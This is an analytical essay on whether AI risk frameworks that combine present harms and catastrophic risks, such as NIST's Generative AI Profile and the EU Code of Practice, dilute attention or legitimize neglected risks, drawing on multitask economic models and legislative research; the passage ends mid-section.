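# Whether combined AI risk lists dilute attention or legitimize neglected risks

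## Combined AI risk lists and the two claims about them

A combined risk list is a framework that covers both present harms and catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. Present harms are damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Catastrophic risks are possible large-scale harms, such as mass casualties, from misuse or failure of AI. Governments, standards bodies and companies write these lists to tell organizations that build or use AI what to look for. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether both kinds of danger belong in the same document. Critics think a long list spreads effort across too many risks. Defenders think it gives some risks official recognition or legal force that they would not get alone.

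NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, is a compact example. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Department of Commerce, and generative AI covers systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The profile names twelve risks:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
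2. Confabulation: false content that a system presents with confidence.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks or misuse of personal information.
5. Environmental impacts, chiefly from the energy that computing consumes.
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
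7. Human-AI configuration: people who trust a system too much or too little, or grow emotionally attached to it.
8. Information integrity: accidental misinformation and deliberate disinformation.
9. Information security: help for hackers, and attacks on the AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected work, or exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children.
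12. Value chain and component integration: outside data or software that nobody has properly checked.

The NIST profile does not include loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had some evidence and set aside the "speculative risks" of more advanced systems. A combined list can therefore include one catastrophic risk and leave out another.

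There is also no agreed threshold for catastrophe. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets it at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs. That paper is about AI companies' safety frameworks, which are mostly dedicated lists that cover catastrophic risks and little else.

### How much legal weight a list carries

The profile builds on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and both are voluntary. The executive branch can also have them rewritten. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the 2023 framework. Still, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) that companies that adopt the profile's practices may be able to cite them as a defence against claims of negligence or bias.

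A binding rule works differently. The EU's AI Act obliges companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to those models. A rule that makes the same organizations manage many different harms is an omnibus regime. (An omnibus bill is something else, a single piece of legislation that changes many laws at once.)

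A code that helps companies show compliance with a law falls between a voluntary framework and a binding rule. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one example, and companies can choose whether to sign it. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, compare it to an instruction manual. A developer who follows it gets a "presumption of compliance" with the EU's AI Act, while one who doesn't must demonstrate compliance another way.

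The finished code is a tiered list that requires providers to assess some risks and leaves others to their judgment. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that providers draw up their own list of further risks from broader types, which include risks to fundamental rights.

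Much of the argument about these documents depends on enforcement hooks, which are legal duties, defences or powers that an authority or court can use to act on a listed risk. The AI Act's duty to assess systemic risk is one example. The defence that Davis Wright Tremaine had in mind would be a weaker one, because it helps the company rather than the person harmed.

### The dilution claim

The dilution claim is that adding risks to a list lowers the attention or effort each one gets. In its strongest form, the claim doesn't assume bad faith. A developer has a limited number of people who can design and run tests, a regulator has a limited number who can read the results, and every new entry draws on the same people. Some entries require a policy document, while others require specialists and long experiments. A company short of time can finish the easy items and end up with complete paperwork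 but little knowledge of the gravest danger. Critics who call such lists checklists have this problem in mind.

The first draft of the EU code named six systemic risks, from cyber offence to large-scale discrimination, and invited companies to consider others, including harm to "human agency" and to society as a whole. In November 2024, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, called the list "overbroad" in *On the EU AI Code of Practice* and wrote that it "risks spreading company and regulator attention too thin".

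Brundage and Ball would keep only risks that a developer can measure before release, using formal evaluations that compare a new model with those already on the market. Any risk added later would also have to be extreme, equivalent to more than $10 billion in damage, which is a tenth of the figure in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They would keep five of the six risks and drop discrimination, but they do not explain why. Researchers can also test a model for bias before release, so leaving discrimination out needs some other justification.

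The British government took a similar position in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ministers presented this as a way to focus more on the most serious risks.

People who focus on present harms make the same claim in the opposite direction, that catastrophic risks draw attention away from present ones. CDT Europe, a human rights group in Brussels, took this view of the same first draft that Brundage and Ball read. Its *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) argued that there was little evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of CBRN or cyber attacks. It said that spending heavily on those risks at the expense of documented ones would be "a poor allocation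 of providers' limited capacities". Hugging Face, which hosts open models, likewise objected in its *EU AI Act* comments that the draft discounted more likely risks. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, wanted the EU to separate actual from speculative risk when it set companies' duties.

CDT Europe's version of the dilution claim rests on a judgment about what models could do at the end of 2024, and such judgments go out of date. But it shows that both sides make the claim, each suspecting that the other's risks are drawing attention away from its own.

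Three effects hide inside the claim, and each calls for its own evidence:

- Less attention: officials, journalists or the public notice a risk less, or worry about it less, once it shares a document with others.
- Less effort: companies and regulators put fewer staff hours, tests or inspections into each risk. Effort can fall while attention holds steady, as when everyone talks about a danger and nobody has the budget to test for it.
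- Vaguer wording: drafters reach for phrases loose enough to fit many situations, so that a reader cannot tell what to measure. Brundage and Ball asked how any company could assess the negative effects of a model on society as a whole. CDT Europe made the same complaint about "loss of control", which it found "fuzzily conceptualised".

The dilution claim is easy to confuse with the distraction argument, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk, which they treat as the risk of human extinction, brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion, lets companies steer that discussion towards the future, and turns legislators towards systems that do not yet exist. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts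 from the real harms of today. The distraction argument is about whether public talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harm, while the dilution claim is about what happens to any entry when a list grows. Someone could accept either one and reject the other.

### The legitimation claim

The legitimation claim is that a shared list gives a neglected risk official standing or legal force it would otherwise lack. Catastrophic risks and present harms stand to gain different things from such a list.

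A combined list could give catastrophic risks more legitimacy in government. A legislator may dismiss a warning about machines beyond human control as science fiction, and an agency may have nobody assigned to consider it. If the same warning appears on a list whose other entries the agency already accepts, somebody has to take responsibility for it, report on it and ask for money. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh comes closest to saying this outright in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025). She argues that visible short-term safety benefits can "legitimize and sustain" investment in long-term existential risk, and that a broad agenda makes coalitions easier because security specialists, ethicists and safety engineers find their own expertise recognised in it. She was defending a broad agenda, though, and we still need evidence that a list would have the same effects.

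In May 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, asked NIST to add loss of control and five other risks to its list of twelve (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024, *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*). Their request suggests they thought a place on an official list was worth having. NIST did not add loss of control.

A combined list would give regulators a legal basis for enforcing action on present harms. This argument became public in March 2025, when the third draft of the EU code moved discrimination from the compulsory tier to the optional one. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the European Commission. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) argued that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that the most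 influential providers "must assess and mitigate" them. In their view, a code could not narrow what the legislature had agreed.

In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 described what would happen if a company could choose which of these risks to assess. Outside assessors would examine only the risks the company picked, and businesses that build products on its model would have no claim to information about the rest. Protecting rights and children would then depend on "discretionary business decisions".

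Present harms can also lose legitimacy. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that if safety means only preventing catastrophe, experts on present harms drop out of political deliberation about it, and researchers have to justify work on today's systems by showing that it helps reduce some future disaster. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends this concern to testing. It argues that safety frameworks shape which evaluations get built, so a narrow scope could become the default for evaluating AI in general.

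### Compared with what?

The two claims are compatible because they compare a combined list with different alternatives. For any one risk, let *N* be the effort it gets when no list names it, *C* the effort it gets under a combined list, and *D* the effort it would get under a list dedicated to it. The dilution claim is that *C* is smaller than *D*, and the legitimation claim is that *C* is larger than *N*. Both are true whenever *N* < *C* < *D*.

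Murray and colleagues seem to have accepted both claims. They asked NIST to add six risks, and in the same submission they complained that the draft marked several hundred actions as foundational and asked NIST to sort the actions into core and non-core. CDT Europe objected to resources going to the wrong risks and, in the same document, proposed adding privacy, mass surveillance and sexual abuse imagery to the list.

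Whether to block a combined list depends on what would replace it. Suppose blocking it leads to a dedicated list for one of its risks with probability *p*, and otherwise to no list. Blocking is better for that risk only if *pD* + (1 − *p*)*N* is greater than *C*, where *D*, *N* and *C* are the values to that risk of a dedicated list, no list and a combined list. This means *p* must exceed (*C* − *N*)/(*D* − *N*). With invented values of 10, 1 and 4 for *D*, *N* and *C*, the threshold is one third. A critic who thinks a dedicated list is likely and a defender who thinks it is very unlikely can therefore disagree about blocking the combined list even if they agree on how much it dilutes attention.

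The British dispute followed this pattern. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the minister cited other programmes in his department that dealt with bias, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether any plan remained to address such harms outside the AI Security Institute. A single decision can give catastrophic risk a dedicated body while leaving present harms without one.

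### What would count as evidence

Because the comparisons differ, a single observation rarely settles both claims. If an agency starts work on CBRN after the risk appears on a combined list, that supports the legitimation claim, but the dilution claim could still be true because a dedicated list might have produced more work. Timing can also mislead, since institutions tend to list risks they have already begun to take seriously, and a rise in effort after listing may have started before it.

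| Part of the claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution: less attention | Concern about a risk, or coverage of it, falls when other risks appear beside it | Concern about each risk holds steady, or all rise together |
| Dilution: less effort | Organizations with longer lists do less testing or inspection per risk than those with dedicated lists | Budgets grow with the list, or one team and one set of tests serve several risks |
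| Dilution: vaguer wording | Combined documents define a risk more loosely, with fewer thresholds, than dedicated documents of the same period | The definitions and thresholds are equally precise in both |
| Legitimation: standing for catastrophic risk | Bodies that had ignored a risk give it staff, money or a mandate after listing, and similar bodies without a list do not | The entry stays on paper, or the staff and money came through a dedicated channel |
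| Legitimation: enforcement hooks for present harms | A court, regulator or litigant relies on the entry, and loses that option if drafters remove it | Nobody invokes the entry, or older law on discrimination or privacy would have given the same result |

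## Theory: what models of many tasks and package deals predict

Most of the theory relevant to combined lists predates them. Economists' models of workers with several duties come close to the dilution claim. The legitimation claim is related to research on legislatures and negotiation, where a proposal that would fail alone sometimes passes as part of a package.

### One company with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) uses a dispute about teachers' pay to explain the problem. Supporters of tying pay to pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Both groups could be right, because a reward affects how hard people work and what they work on.

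In their model, a principal (such as an employer or regulator) wants several tasks done, and an agent decides how much effort to put into each. The principal sees only imperfect measures of the results. The agent adds effort to a task until the extra reward only just makes up for the extra burden, which can depend on how much effort the agent puts into other tasks.

A two-task version is enough to test the dilution claim. Let task 1 be bias testing and task 2 be work on loss of control, and let e₁ and e₂ be the effort a company puts into each. The rewards per unit of effort, a₁ and a₂, stand for anything the company gains by doing the work, such as avoided fines, easier sales or a better reputation. Suppose the company's total cost is

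½(e₁² + e₂² + 2g·e₁·e₂)

where g is a number between −1 and 1. If g is positive, the tasks compete, perhaps because they need the same engineers, and more of one makes the other costlier. If g is negative, they help each other. Setting each reward equal to the cost of a little more effort gives a₁ = e₁ + g·e₂ and a₂ = e₂ + g·e₁. The solution is

e₁ = (a₁ − g·a₂)/(1 − g²)

e₂ = (a₂ − g·a₁)/(1 − g²)

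If a formula gives a negative effort for one task, the company does none of that task and chooses its effort on the other as if it were the only one.

Let a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.6, on the guess that bias testing brings a higher return because customers and regulators can check it more easily. All these numbers are illustrative, and only their pattern matters.

| Situation | Effort on bias testing | Effort on loss of control |
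|---|---|---|
| Company does only bias testing | 1.00 | none |
| Company does only loss-of-control work | none | 0.60 |
| Both rewarded, tasks compete (g = 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Both rewarded, tasks help each other (g = −0.5) | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| No reward for loss of control, tasks compete | 1.00 | 0 |
| No reward for loss of control, tasks help each other | 1.33 | 0.67 |

When the tasks compete, the dilution claim holds by a wide margin in this example. Loss-of-control work drops by almost four fifths, from 0.60 to 0.13, while bias testing drops by only 7 percent. The entry with the weaker reward takes nearly all of the loss, whereas critics who talk of spreading attention thin seem to imagine every entry losing a little.

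When work on one task helps with the other, the dilution claim is false, and both get more effort than they would alone. A good deal therefore depends on the sign of g, which probably varies between pairs of risks. A company that builds a secure way for outsiders to test its model, or software that runs thousands of test prompts, can use it to test for both bias and loss of control. But a biologist who checks whether a model helps with weapons is unlikely to be able to help much with discrimination.

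### What an unlisted risk gets

Suppose no list includes loss of control, so a₂ is zero. If the tasks compete, the company does no loss-of-control work, and the combined list's effort of 0.13 is a gain. In the terms of the earlier comparison, *N* is 0, *C* is 0.13 and *D* is 0.60, so both claims are true. Blocking the combined list would increase expected effort on loss of control only if the chance of getting a dedicated list instead were above 22 percent.

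When the tasks compete, however, the company does some loss-of-control work only if a₂ is greater than g·a₁, which is 0.5 here. If listing the risk raised its reward from 0 to 0.4, effort would stay at zero. A voluntary list that nobody checks could easily raise the reward too little, so the legitimation claim holds only if the entry brings enough money, scrutiny or legal force.

Working on an unlisted risk may also bring some reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who do some work willingly, and AI companies have voluntarily written safety frameworks about catastrophic risk. If a company already does some of the work, only the increase can be attributed to a list.

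A bigger problem for the dilution claim is that the model doesn't include the document. The figure of 0.60 describes a company with no bias testing to do. If discrimination law requires the company to test for bias, moving loss of control to a separate list leaves the same staff with the same two tasks, and effort stays at 0.13. A dedicated list does better only if it brings separate staff or a higher reward, or if the company stops some of its other work. By this reasoning, Brundage and Ball's plan to drop discrimination from the EU code would free effort for the remaining risks only to the extent that companies then did less about discrimination.

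A regulator can raise the reward for the neglected task instead of shortening the list. In the competing case, raising a₂ to 0.95 brings loss-of-control work back to 0.60 and leaves bias testing at 0.70. A regulator who cut the reward for bias testing instead would have to lower a₁ to 0.3 to bring loss-of-control work back to 0.60, which would stop bias testing altogether.

### When one task is hard to measure

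So far the regulator could reward both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom were more interested in cases where the principal can measure only one. If the agent does some of the unmeasured task without any reward, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to B₁ − g·B₂ in the notation used here, where B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. If g is 0.5 and loss-of-control work is twice as valuable as bias testing, the best reward for bias testing is zero, because any bonus for it would pull people away from the more valuable work.

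They use this reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common. A homeowner can measure how late the work is, but not how careful the builder is or how good the builder's advice is. A builder rushing to earn the bonus may skimp on both care and advice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if a principal has two workers and can divide the tasks freely, one worker should take the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest to measure. The principal can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. This favours separate teams for different AI risks, but those teams could still work from a single list. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that some tasks can't be separated, such as speed and quality in the same piece of work.

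The evidence cited for models of many tasks comes from private firms. In the electronics industry, for example, companies tended to employ their own sales staff where they had trouble measuring what each person sold. In AI regulation, by contrast, no single party sets the rewards. A developer answers to customers, investors, courts and several governments, so if a regulator lowers one reward, the others may still dominate.

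The model also gives neither camp's risks an advantage. Loss of control and effects on society as a whole, which critics of the EU code's first draft found too vague, are both hard to measure. They would lose attention to risks that can be checked with something like a standard bias test or a set of questions about dangerous pathogens.

### Agencies with too many goals

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, applies this theory to government. He argues that agencies will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency is honest, works hard and shares the legislature's aims, because its overseers reward what they can see.

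An agency could in theory avoid this problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal, but Biber thinks many won't. Public agencies often pay less than private employers, so they use their mission to attract staff. They hire from professions whose members already believe in that mission, so few staff support a goal that is added later.

His main case is the US Forest Service. Congress set it up around 1900 to protect water supplies and produce timber. A 1960 law added recreation, grazing and wildlife to its stated purposes, and a 1976 law required it to maintain a diversity of plants and animals. The Service formally had a combined list with legal force, yet logging in the national forests reached record levels in the 1980s. Biologists had warned in the 1970s that cutting old forest threatened the spotted owl, but the Service was slow to collect information about the owl. In 1991,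 congressional auditors found that the Service and a sister agency regularly failed to do the wildlife monitoring their own plans called for.

The case fits the theory well. Timber is easy to count, while one researcher in the 1980s estimated that tracking one bird species in one forest could cost more than $1 million a year. In the 1950s, more than nine in ten of the Service's professional staff were foresters. Some of its planning software required a minimum amount of logging, regardless of the effect on everything else.

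But Biber admits that the White House and powerful members of Congress also pushed for timber, so measurement can't be the only cause. And a study of one agency can't show how common the pattern is. That requires comparisons across many agencies, like Christopher Carrigan's.

The history gives the legitimation claim only limited support. Wildlife was among the Service's legal purposes for decades before the agency's behaviour changed much. Many observers credited the eventual change to lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act, a dedicated law that lets private citizens sue. Biber thinks the broader mandates probably helped too, by bringing people from other professions into the agency. This suggests that listing a concern can change behaviour slowly, through hiring, and that a means of enforcement works faster.

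Biber sets out five remedies:

- The legislature takes the decision back. In 1964, Congress reserved to itself the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. It doesn't have time to do this often.
- The legislature splits the agency. Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission so that the people promoting nuclear power no longer regulated its safety. Splitting works badly when the goals are closely connected, as with logging and recreation on the same land.
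- The legislature forces the agency to study what it neglects. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to write statements on the environmental effects of their major actions. A resistant agency may change little.
- A second agency comments on the first one's decisions. This takes little effort from the legislature but may be easy to ignore.
- A second agency gets the power to block those decisions. Biber expects this to work best at securing a minimum standard, at the price of more litigation or more supervision from above.

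The British government's decision to take bias out of the AI Security Institute's remit resembles a split. Splitting may be easier in AI than in forestry, because two bodies can test copies of the same model without interfering with each other, whereas nobody can log a hillside and keep it as wilderness. Repairs are harder to separate than tests, because retraining a model to fix one fault can change how it behaves elsewhere. A split also helps the neglected goal only if someone takes that goal on, which Michael Birtwistle doubted would happen in the British case.

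### When no choice improves everything

In the multitask model, the company knows how to improve on each risk and only has to decide how hard to try. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z while rewarding only A*, study a different difficulty, in which people can't find a change that helps. In their computer simulations, organizations with many weakly related performance goals fell into what they call a "performance freeze", because members couldn't identify choices that improved performance on all the goals. The freeze occurred even when employees worked independently, and it got worse the more their actions affected one another.

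An organization that rejects any change with a downside could end up rejecting nearly everything as its list of goals grows. Suppose a proposed change has an even chance of helping or harming each goal, independently of the others. With four goals, one change in 16 would harm none of them. With twelve, the number of risks in the NIST profile, it would be one in 4,096.

The simulated organizations could free themselves by paying attention to only some of the goals, giving different goals to different units, or pursuing different goals at different times. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that people with limited reasoning ability may do better with an incomplete set of goals than with a full one.

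This is a stronger argument for short lists than the multitask model, because it doesn't depend on a shortage of staff. But it's doubtful how far it applies to AI. For most entries on a combined list, a company is expected to assess the risk and reduce it where necessary. It can still make changes that slightly worsen another risk on the list, and it can run twelve assessments side by side. The freeze is more plausible at the next stage, when developers must decide whether to release a model that has improved on some risks and got worse on others.

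The remedies can also be used with a combined list. The EU code's compulsory tier already directs attention to a subset of the risks, and the core actions that Murray and colleagues wanted from NIST would have done the same. A company can also assign discrimination to one team and CBRN to another. The simulations are stronger evidence against a long list with no priorities than against putting both kinds of risk in one document.

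### Hitching a ride on a larger bill

The legitimation claim needs a reason why a risk should do better when listed with others than alone. Congress provides a well-documented example in omnibus bills, which Krutz studied in *Hitching a Ride* (2001). Party leaders build these bills around a core that most members want to pass, then attach other measures, and members have to accept or reject the whole package.

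Krutz identified 242 omnibus bills from 1949 to 1994, and more than 98 percent of them became law. He reports that 86 percent of bills in Congress die before a committee holds a hearing. He also examined 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered from 1979 to 1994, and found that leaders attached 511 of them to an omnibus.

Krutz's results suggest that omnibus bills carried many measures that faced opposition, so leaders probably did not choose only bills that would have passed anyway. Opposition within Congress raised a bill's chance of being attached by up to 30 percentage points, and opposition from the president raised it by up to 39. These are maximum effects, for a bill that otherwise had an even chance.

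Omnibus bills rarely included the biggest proposals. A bill one standard deviation above average in prominence was up to 44 percentage points less likely to be included. Krutz argues that members would resent losing their say on a major change, and that the president would be more willing to veto the package.

Health policy followed this pattern. Krutz counts eight presidents, from Truman to Clinton, who failed to get a full overhaul of health care through Congress. Over the same years, smaller changes became law as parts of budget bills. One of these, known as COBRA after the 1986 bill that contained it, required employers to let departing staff keep their health insurance for up to 18 months at the employer's rate.

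If AI lists work the same way, a modest duty to assess loss of control could pass as part of a list even if a dedicated law on the subject would fail. But the comparison holds only if people badly want the package to pass and it is hard to take apart, and many lists don't meet these conditions. Nobody needed NIST's profile the way Congress needs a budget. Critics of the EU code could attack individual entries while it was still a draft, and drafters moved discrimination to the optional tier without endangering the rest. A member of Congress facing a final vote on an omnibus bill could not have changed one item that way.

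Another difference is that small measures get through Congress partly because busy members don't read the whole package and so don't notice them. Passing a measure this way may create a legal duty, but it won't do much to persuade officials that a risk should be taken seriously. Krutz thinks omnibus bills are worth having, but he counts weaker debate among their drawbacks.

Omnibus bills also suggest a way to avoid both dilution and neglect. Legislators vote on an omnibus bill as a whole, but different agencies can carry out its parts. A legislature could likewise cover bias and loss of control in one AI law and assign them to separate regulators with separate budgets. This would get around the freeze and much of the competition for regulators' time, although the same companies would still have to comply with both parts.

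### Trading across issues

Issue linkage is the negotiator's version of a package deal. Parties who disagree about two issues settle them together, so that each can give way on the one it cares about less. Suppose one group values a rule on discrimination at 5 and expects a rule on loss of control to cost it 2, while a second group has the opposite preferences. If the rules come up one at a time, each group blocks the other's. If they come up together, each group gains 3. (These numbers are invented too.)

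Legislators call this logrolling, and Krutz found signs of it. Measures that sent money to particular places were up to 23 percentage points more likely to be included in an omnibus bill. Packages can also attract broad support. The House passed the omnibus trade act of 1988 by 376 votes to 45, compared with 222 to 153 for a single-subject tariff act in 1930.

Linkage works because the parties want different things. When one party is the most reluctant on every issue, it has nothing to gain from a trade, and the package ends up as the weakest version that everyone will accept. For example, three governments negotiating how strict a testing rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, might accept at most 8, 6 and 2. If they negotiate on that rule alone, they end up at 2. Adding a second rule that the most reluctant government badly wants may persuade it to accept 6 on the first, but if it also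 dislikes the second rule, both rules will be weak.

Legislatures are less exposed to this problem than bodies that work by consensus, because a majority can outvote the most reluctant member. Where everyone has a veto, vague wording is an easy way to get agreement, because each party can read its own meaning into the text. This is one way to end up with the vaguer wording that critics of combined lists complain about.

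Groups concerned about present harms and groups concerned about catastrophic risk seem well placed to trade, since they rank the risks differently. But developers do most of the testing, and a developer that would prefer less testing of every kind gains nothing from a bargain between the two groups. If the list is voluntary, the developer can also refuse to sign. The EU gives companies that sign its code a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A large enough benefit of this kind could persuade companies to accept a strict list. Without one, a longer list may only give reluctant companies more entries to weaken.

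A trade also has to last. If the drafters keep one side's entry but later remove the other's, the losing side gets nothing for its concession and has less reason to cooperate next time.

### Agreeing without the same reasons

Linkage assumes that the two camps want different things and have to make concessions to win each other's consent. Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, think the camps often want the same thing for different reasons. They borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure but not on the principles behind it. Judges do this when they reach the same verdict by different reasoning.

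Maas and Stix apply this idea to researchers who emphasize near-term concerns about AI and those who emphasize long-term ones. They suspect that people exaggerate the gap between the two groups. They argue that even where the gap is real, it needn't prevent cooperation on selected policies, and that both groups would have more influence if they worked together.

Outside access to models is an example of how this might work. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about loss of control can both want independent testers to examine a system before its release, without agreeing on which danger is worse. In the multitask model, g is negative for such measures, so the agreement avoids dilution as well as disagreement.

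The agreement is weaker where the measures have nothing in common. Two camps can easily agree to list both risks, because adding a risk to a list takes almost no resources. If a regulator then has money for one more specialist, it must choose between someone who studies discrimination and someone who studies loss of control, and to make that choice it needs the principles that everyone agreed to leave aside. Maas and Stix propose cooperation on selected issues, which is narrower than listing every risk. Their argument supports shared tools, such as audits and incident reports, better than it supports a long list of separate duties.

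## Documents: what the text of a combined list gives each risk

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that companies will favour the listed risks that are easiest to check. A list can make one risk easier to check than another by naming a test for the first and giving only general advice about the second. NIST's Generative AI Profile is detailed enough for its entries to be compared this way. Comparing the wording can't show how much effort companies put into each risk, because the profile is voluntary and a company can ignore a risk with fifty suggested actions while working hard on one with five.

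### How the profile is built

The profile begins by describing its twelve risks. The rest of the main text is a long series of tables with suggested actions, which NIST sorts under the four functions of its 2023 framework:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and supervise suppliers.
- Map: work out how people will use a system and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and record the results.
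- Manage: decide how to respond to each risk, watch the system after release and deal with incidents.

Each action has a code, advice and tags for the risks it addresses. Action GV-1.3-003, for example, comes under Govern and is tagged CBRN and information security. It advises organizations to plan, before they develop a highly capable model, how they will periodically test for misuse of CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities.

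Most tables end with a line on who should be involved, such as "AI Development" or "Governance and Oversight". These labels cover the whole table, and organizations decide which actions apply to them.

The April 2024 draft had over 400 actions, according to the AI Alliance, an association of technology companies and research institutions. The final version, published that July, has 212. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Tech Policy Press, 2024) likewise reports "more than 200." NIST cut the number of actions by about half while keeping twelve risks. Critics who find another combined list too long could ask for a similar cut in its actions without asking drafters to drop a risk.

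### How many actions each risk gets

The totals below come from a count of the tags in the final text. Many actions have several tags, so the totals add up to more than 212.

| Risk | Actions with this tag | Actions with only this tag |
|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | 73 | 24 |
| Human-AI configuration | 58 | 17 |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | 57 | 13 |
| Information security | 51 | 11 |
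| Value chain and component integration | 36 | 10 |
| CBRN information or capabilities | 31 | 0 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 31 | 2 |
| Data privacy | 29 | 2 |
| Intellectual property | 28 | 1 |
| Confabulation | 18 | 4 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | 14 | 0 |
| Environmental impacts | 4 | 3 |

If every risk had the same number of tags, each would have about 36. CBRN has slightly fewer and bias has many more, so the profile gives bias nearly twice as many actions as CBRN but hardly neglects CBRN.

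The totals are a poor guide to how serious NIST thinks each risk is. Its working group concentrated on governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents and content provenance (records of where text or an image came from). Most of the provenance actions have an information integrity tag, which helps explain why that risk ranks first. The tagging is also imprecise. One action recommends documenting every risk that nobody can measure, but its only tag is information integrity.

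All 31 actions tagged with CBRN are also tagged with at least one other risk, and 14 of them are tagged with bias. By the multitask model's reasoning, sharing an action is good for both risks if the same work serves both. That seems plausible for the action that recommends a purpose-built testing environment, which is tagged with seven risks.

It is less plausible for red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave to help its developers find flaws. One recommended action is to use red-teaming and other outside evaluations for both bias and CBRN. But the profile's appendix describes different kinds of red-teaming. One uses members of the public and works better with large groups, while another uses specialists in fields such as medicine or biotechnology. A company might need both, so this one action could require two separate teams.

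### Tests for bias, stopping points for CBRN

The profile is much more specific about how to measure bias. NIST names three sets of test questions. One of them, Winogender Schemas, consists of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. If a system interprets the two sentences in a pair differently, gender is affecting its answer.

For systems that sort people or give them scores, NIST also names statistical measures. Demographic parity checks whether each group gets a favourable result at the same rate. Equal opportunity checks this only among people who ought to get a favourable result. NIST also suggests checking the training data for things such as a dialect that could stand in for group membership.

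None of the actions NIST recommends for CBRN risk specifies a test. One is to check that systems "properly handle" requests that could lead to weapons creation, but NIST doesn't define proper handling. Another is to evaluate new ways to measure CBRN risk, which suggests that NIST did not consider the existing methods good enough.

CBRN does better on decisions about whether to release or withdraw a model. Of the 17 actions with a CBRN tag and no bias tag, three concern such decisions:

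- Set minimum thresholds that a system must meet before the organization approves its release.
- Prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system whose risk is unacceptable.
- Retrain or withdraw models from outside suppliers if they perform outside defined limits.

These actions could have more effect on a company than a bias benchmark, since failing a threshold would stop a release. But NIST leaves every threshold to the organization, so a company could follow the advice fully and still set a CBRN threshold that no model would ever fail. The bias actions have the same weakness, because NIST names measures of unfairness without setting an acceptable gap between groups.

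NIST also recommends involving different people for the two risks. If a system may raise national security risks, it recommends involving national security professionals. For bias, it recommends teams from varied backgrounds and direct contact with the communities a system might affect. It doesn't make a specific position responsible for either risk.

The advice on measuring CBRN risk is looser, apparently because that risk was hard to measure, whereas researchers had already built standard tests for bias. Critics of combined lists complain about this kind of vague wording, but blaming the combined format would require a dedicated document from the same period that did better. The obvious candidate is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft on misuse alone. The institute, then part of NIST, released it in the same month as the final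 profile, and it has a whole section on the difficulty of mapping and measuring misuse risks.

The misuse draft also complicates the choice between a combined list and a dedicated document, because NIST produced both at the same time. Including misuse risk on the combined list evidently did not prevent it from getting its own document, though the staff who wrote one may have had less time for the other.

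### Too broad and too narrow

The draft CBRN entry called the risk "CBRN Information" and defined it as easier access to "materially nefarious information" about CBRN weapons or "other dangerous biological materials". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biological threats, argued in its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* of June 2024 that this wording was both too broad and too narrow.

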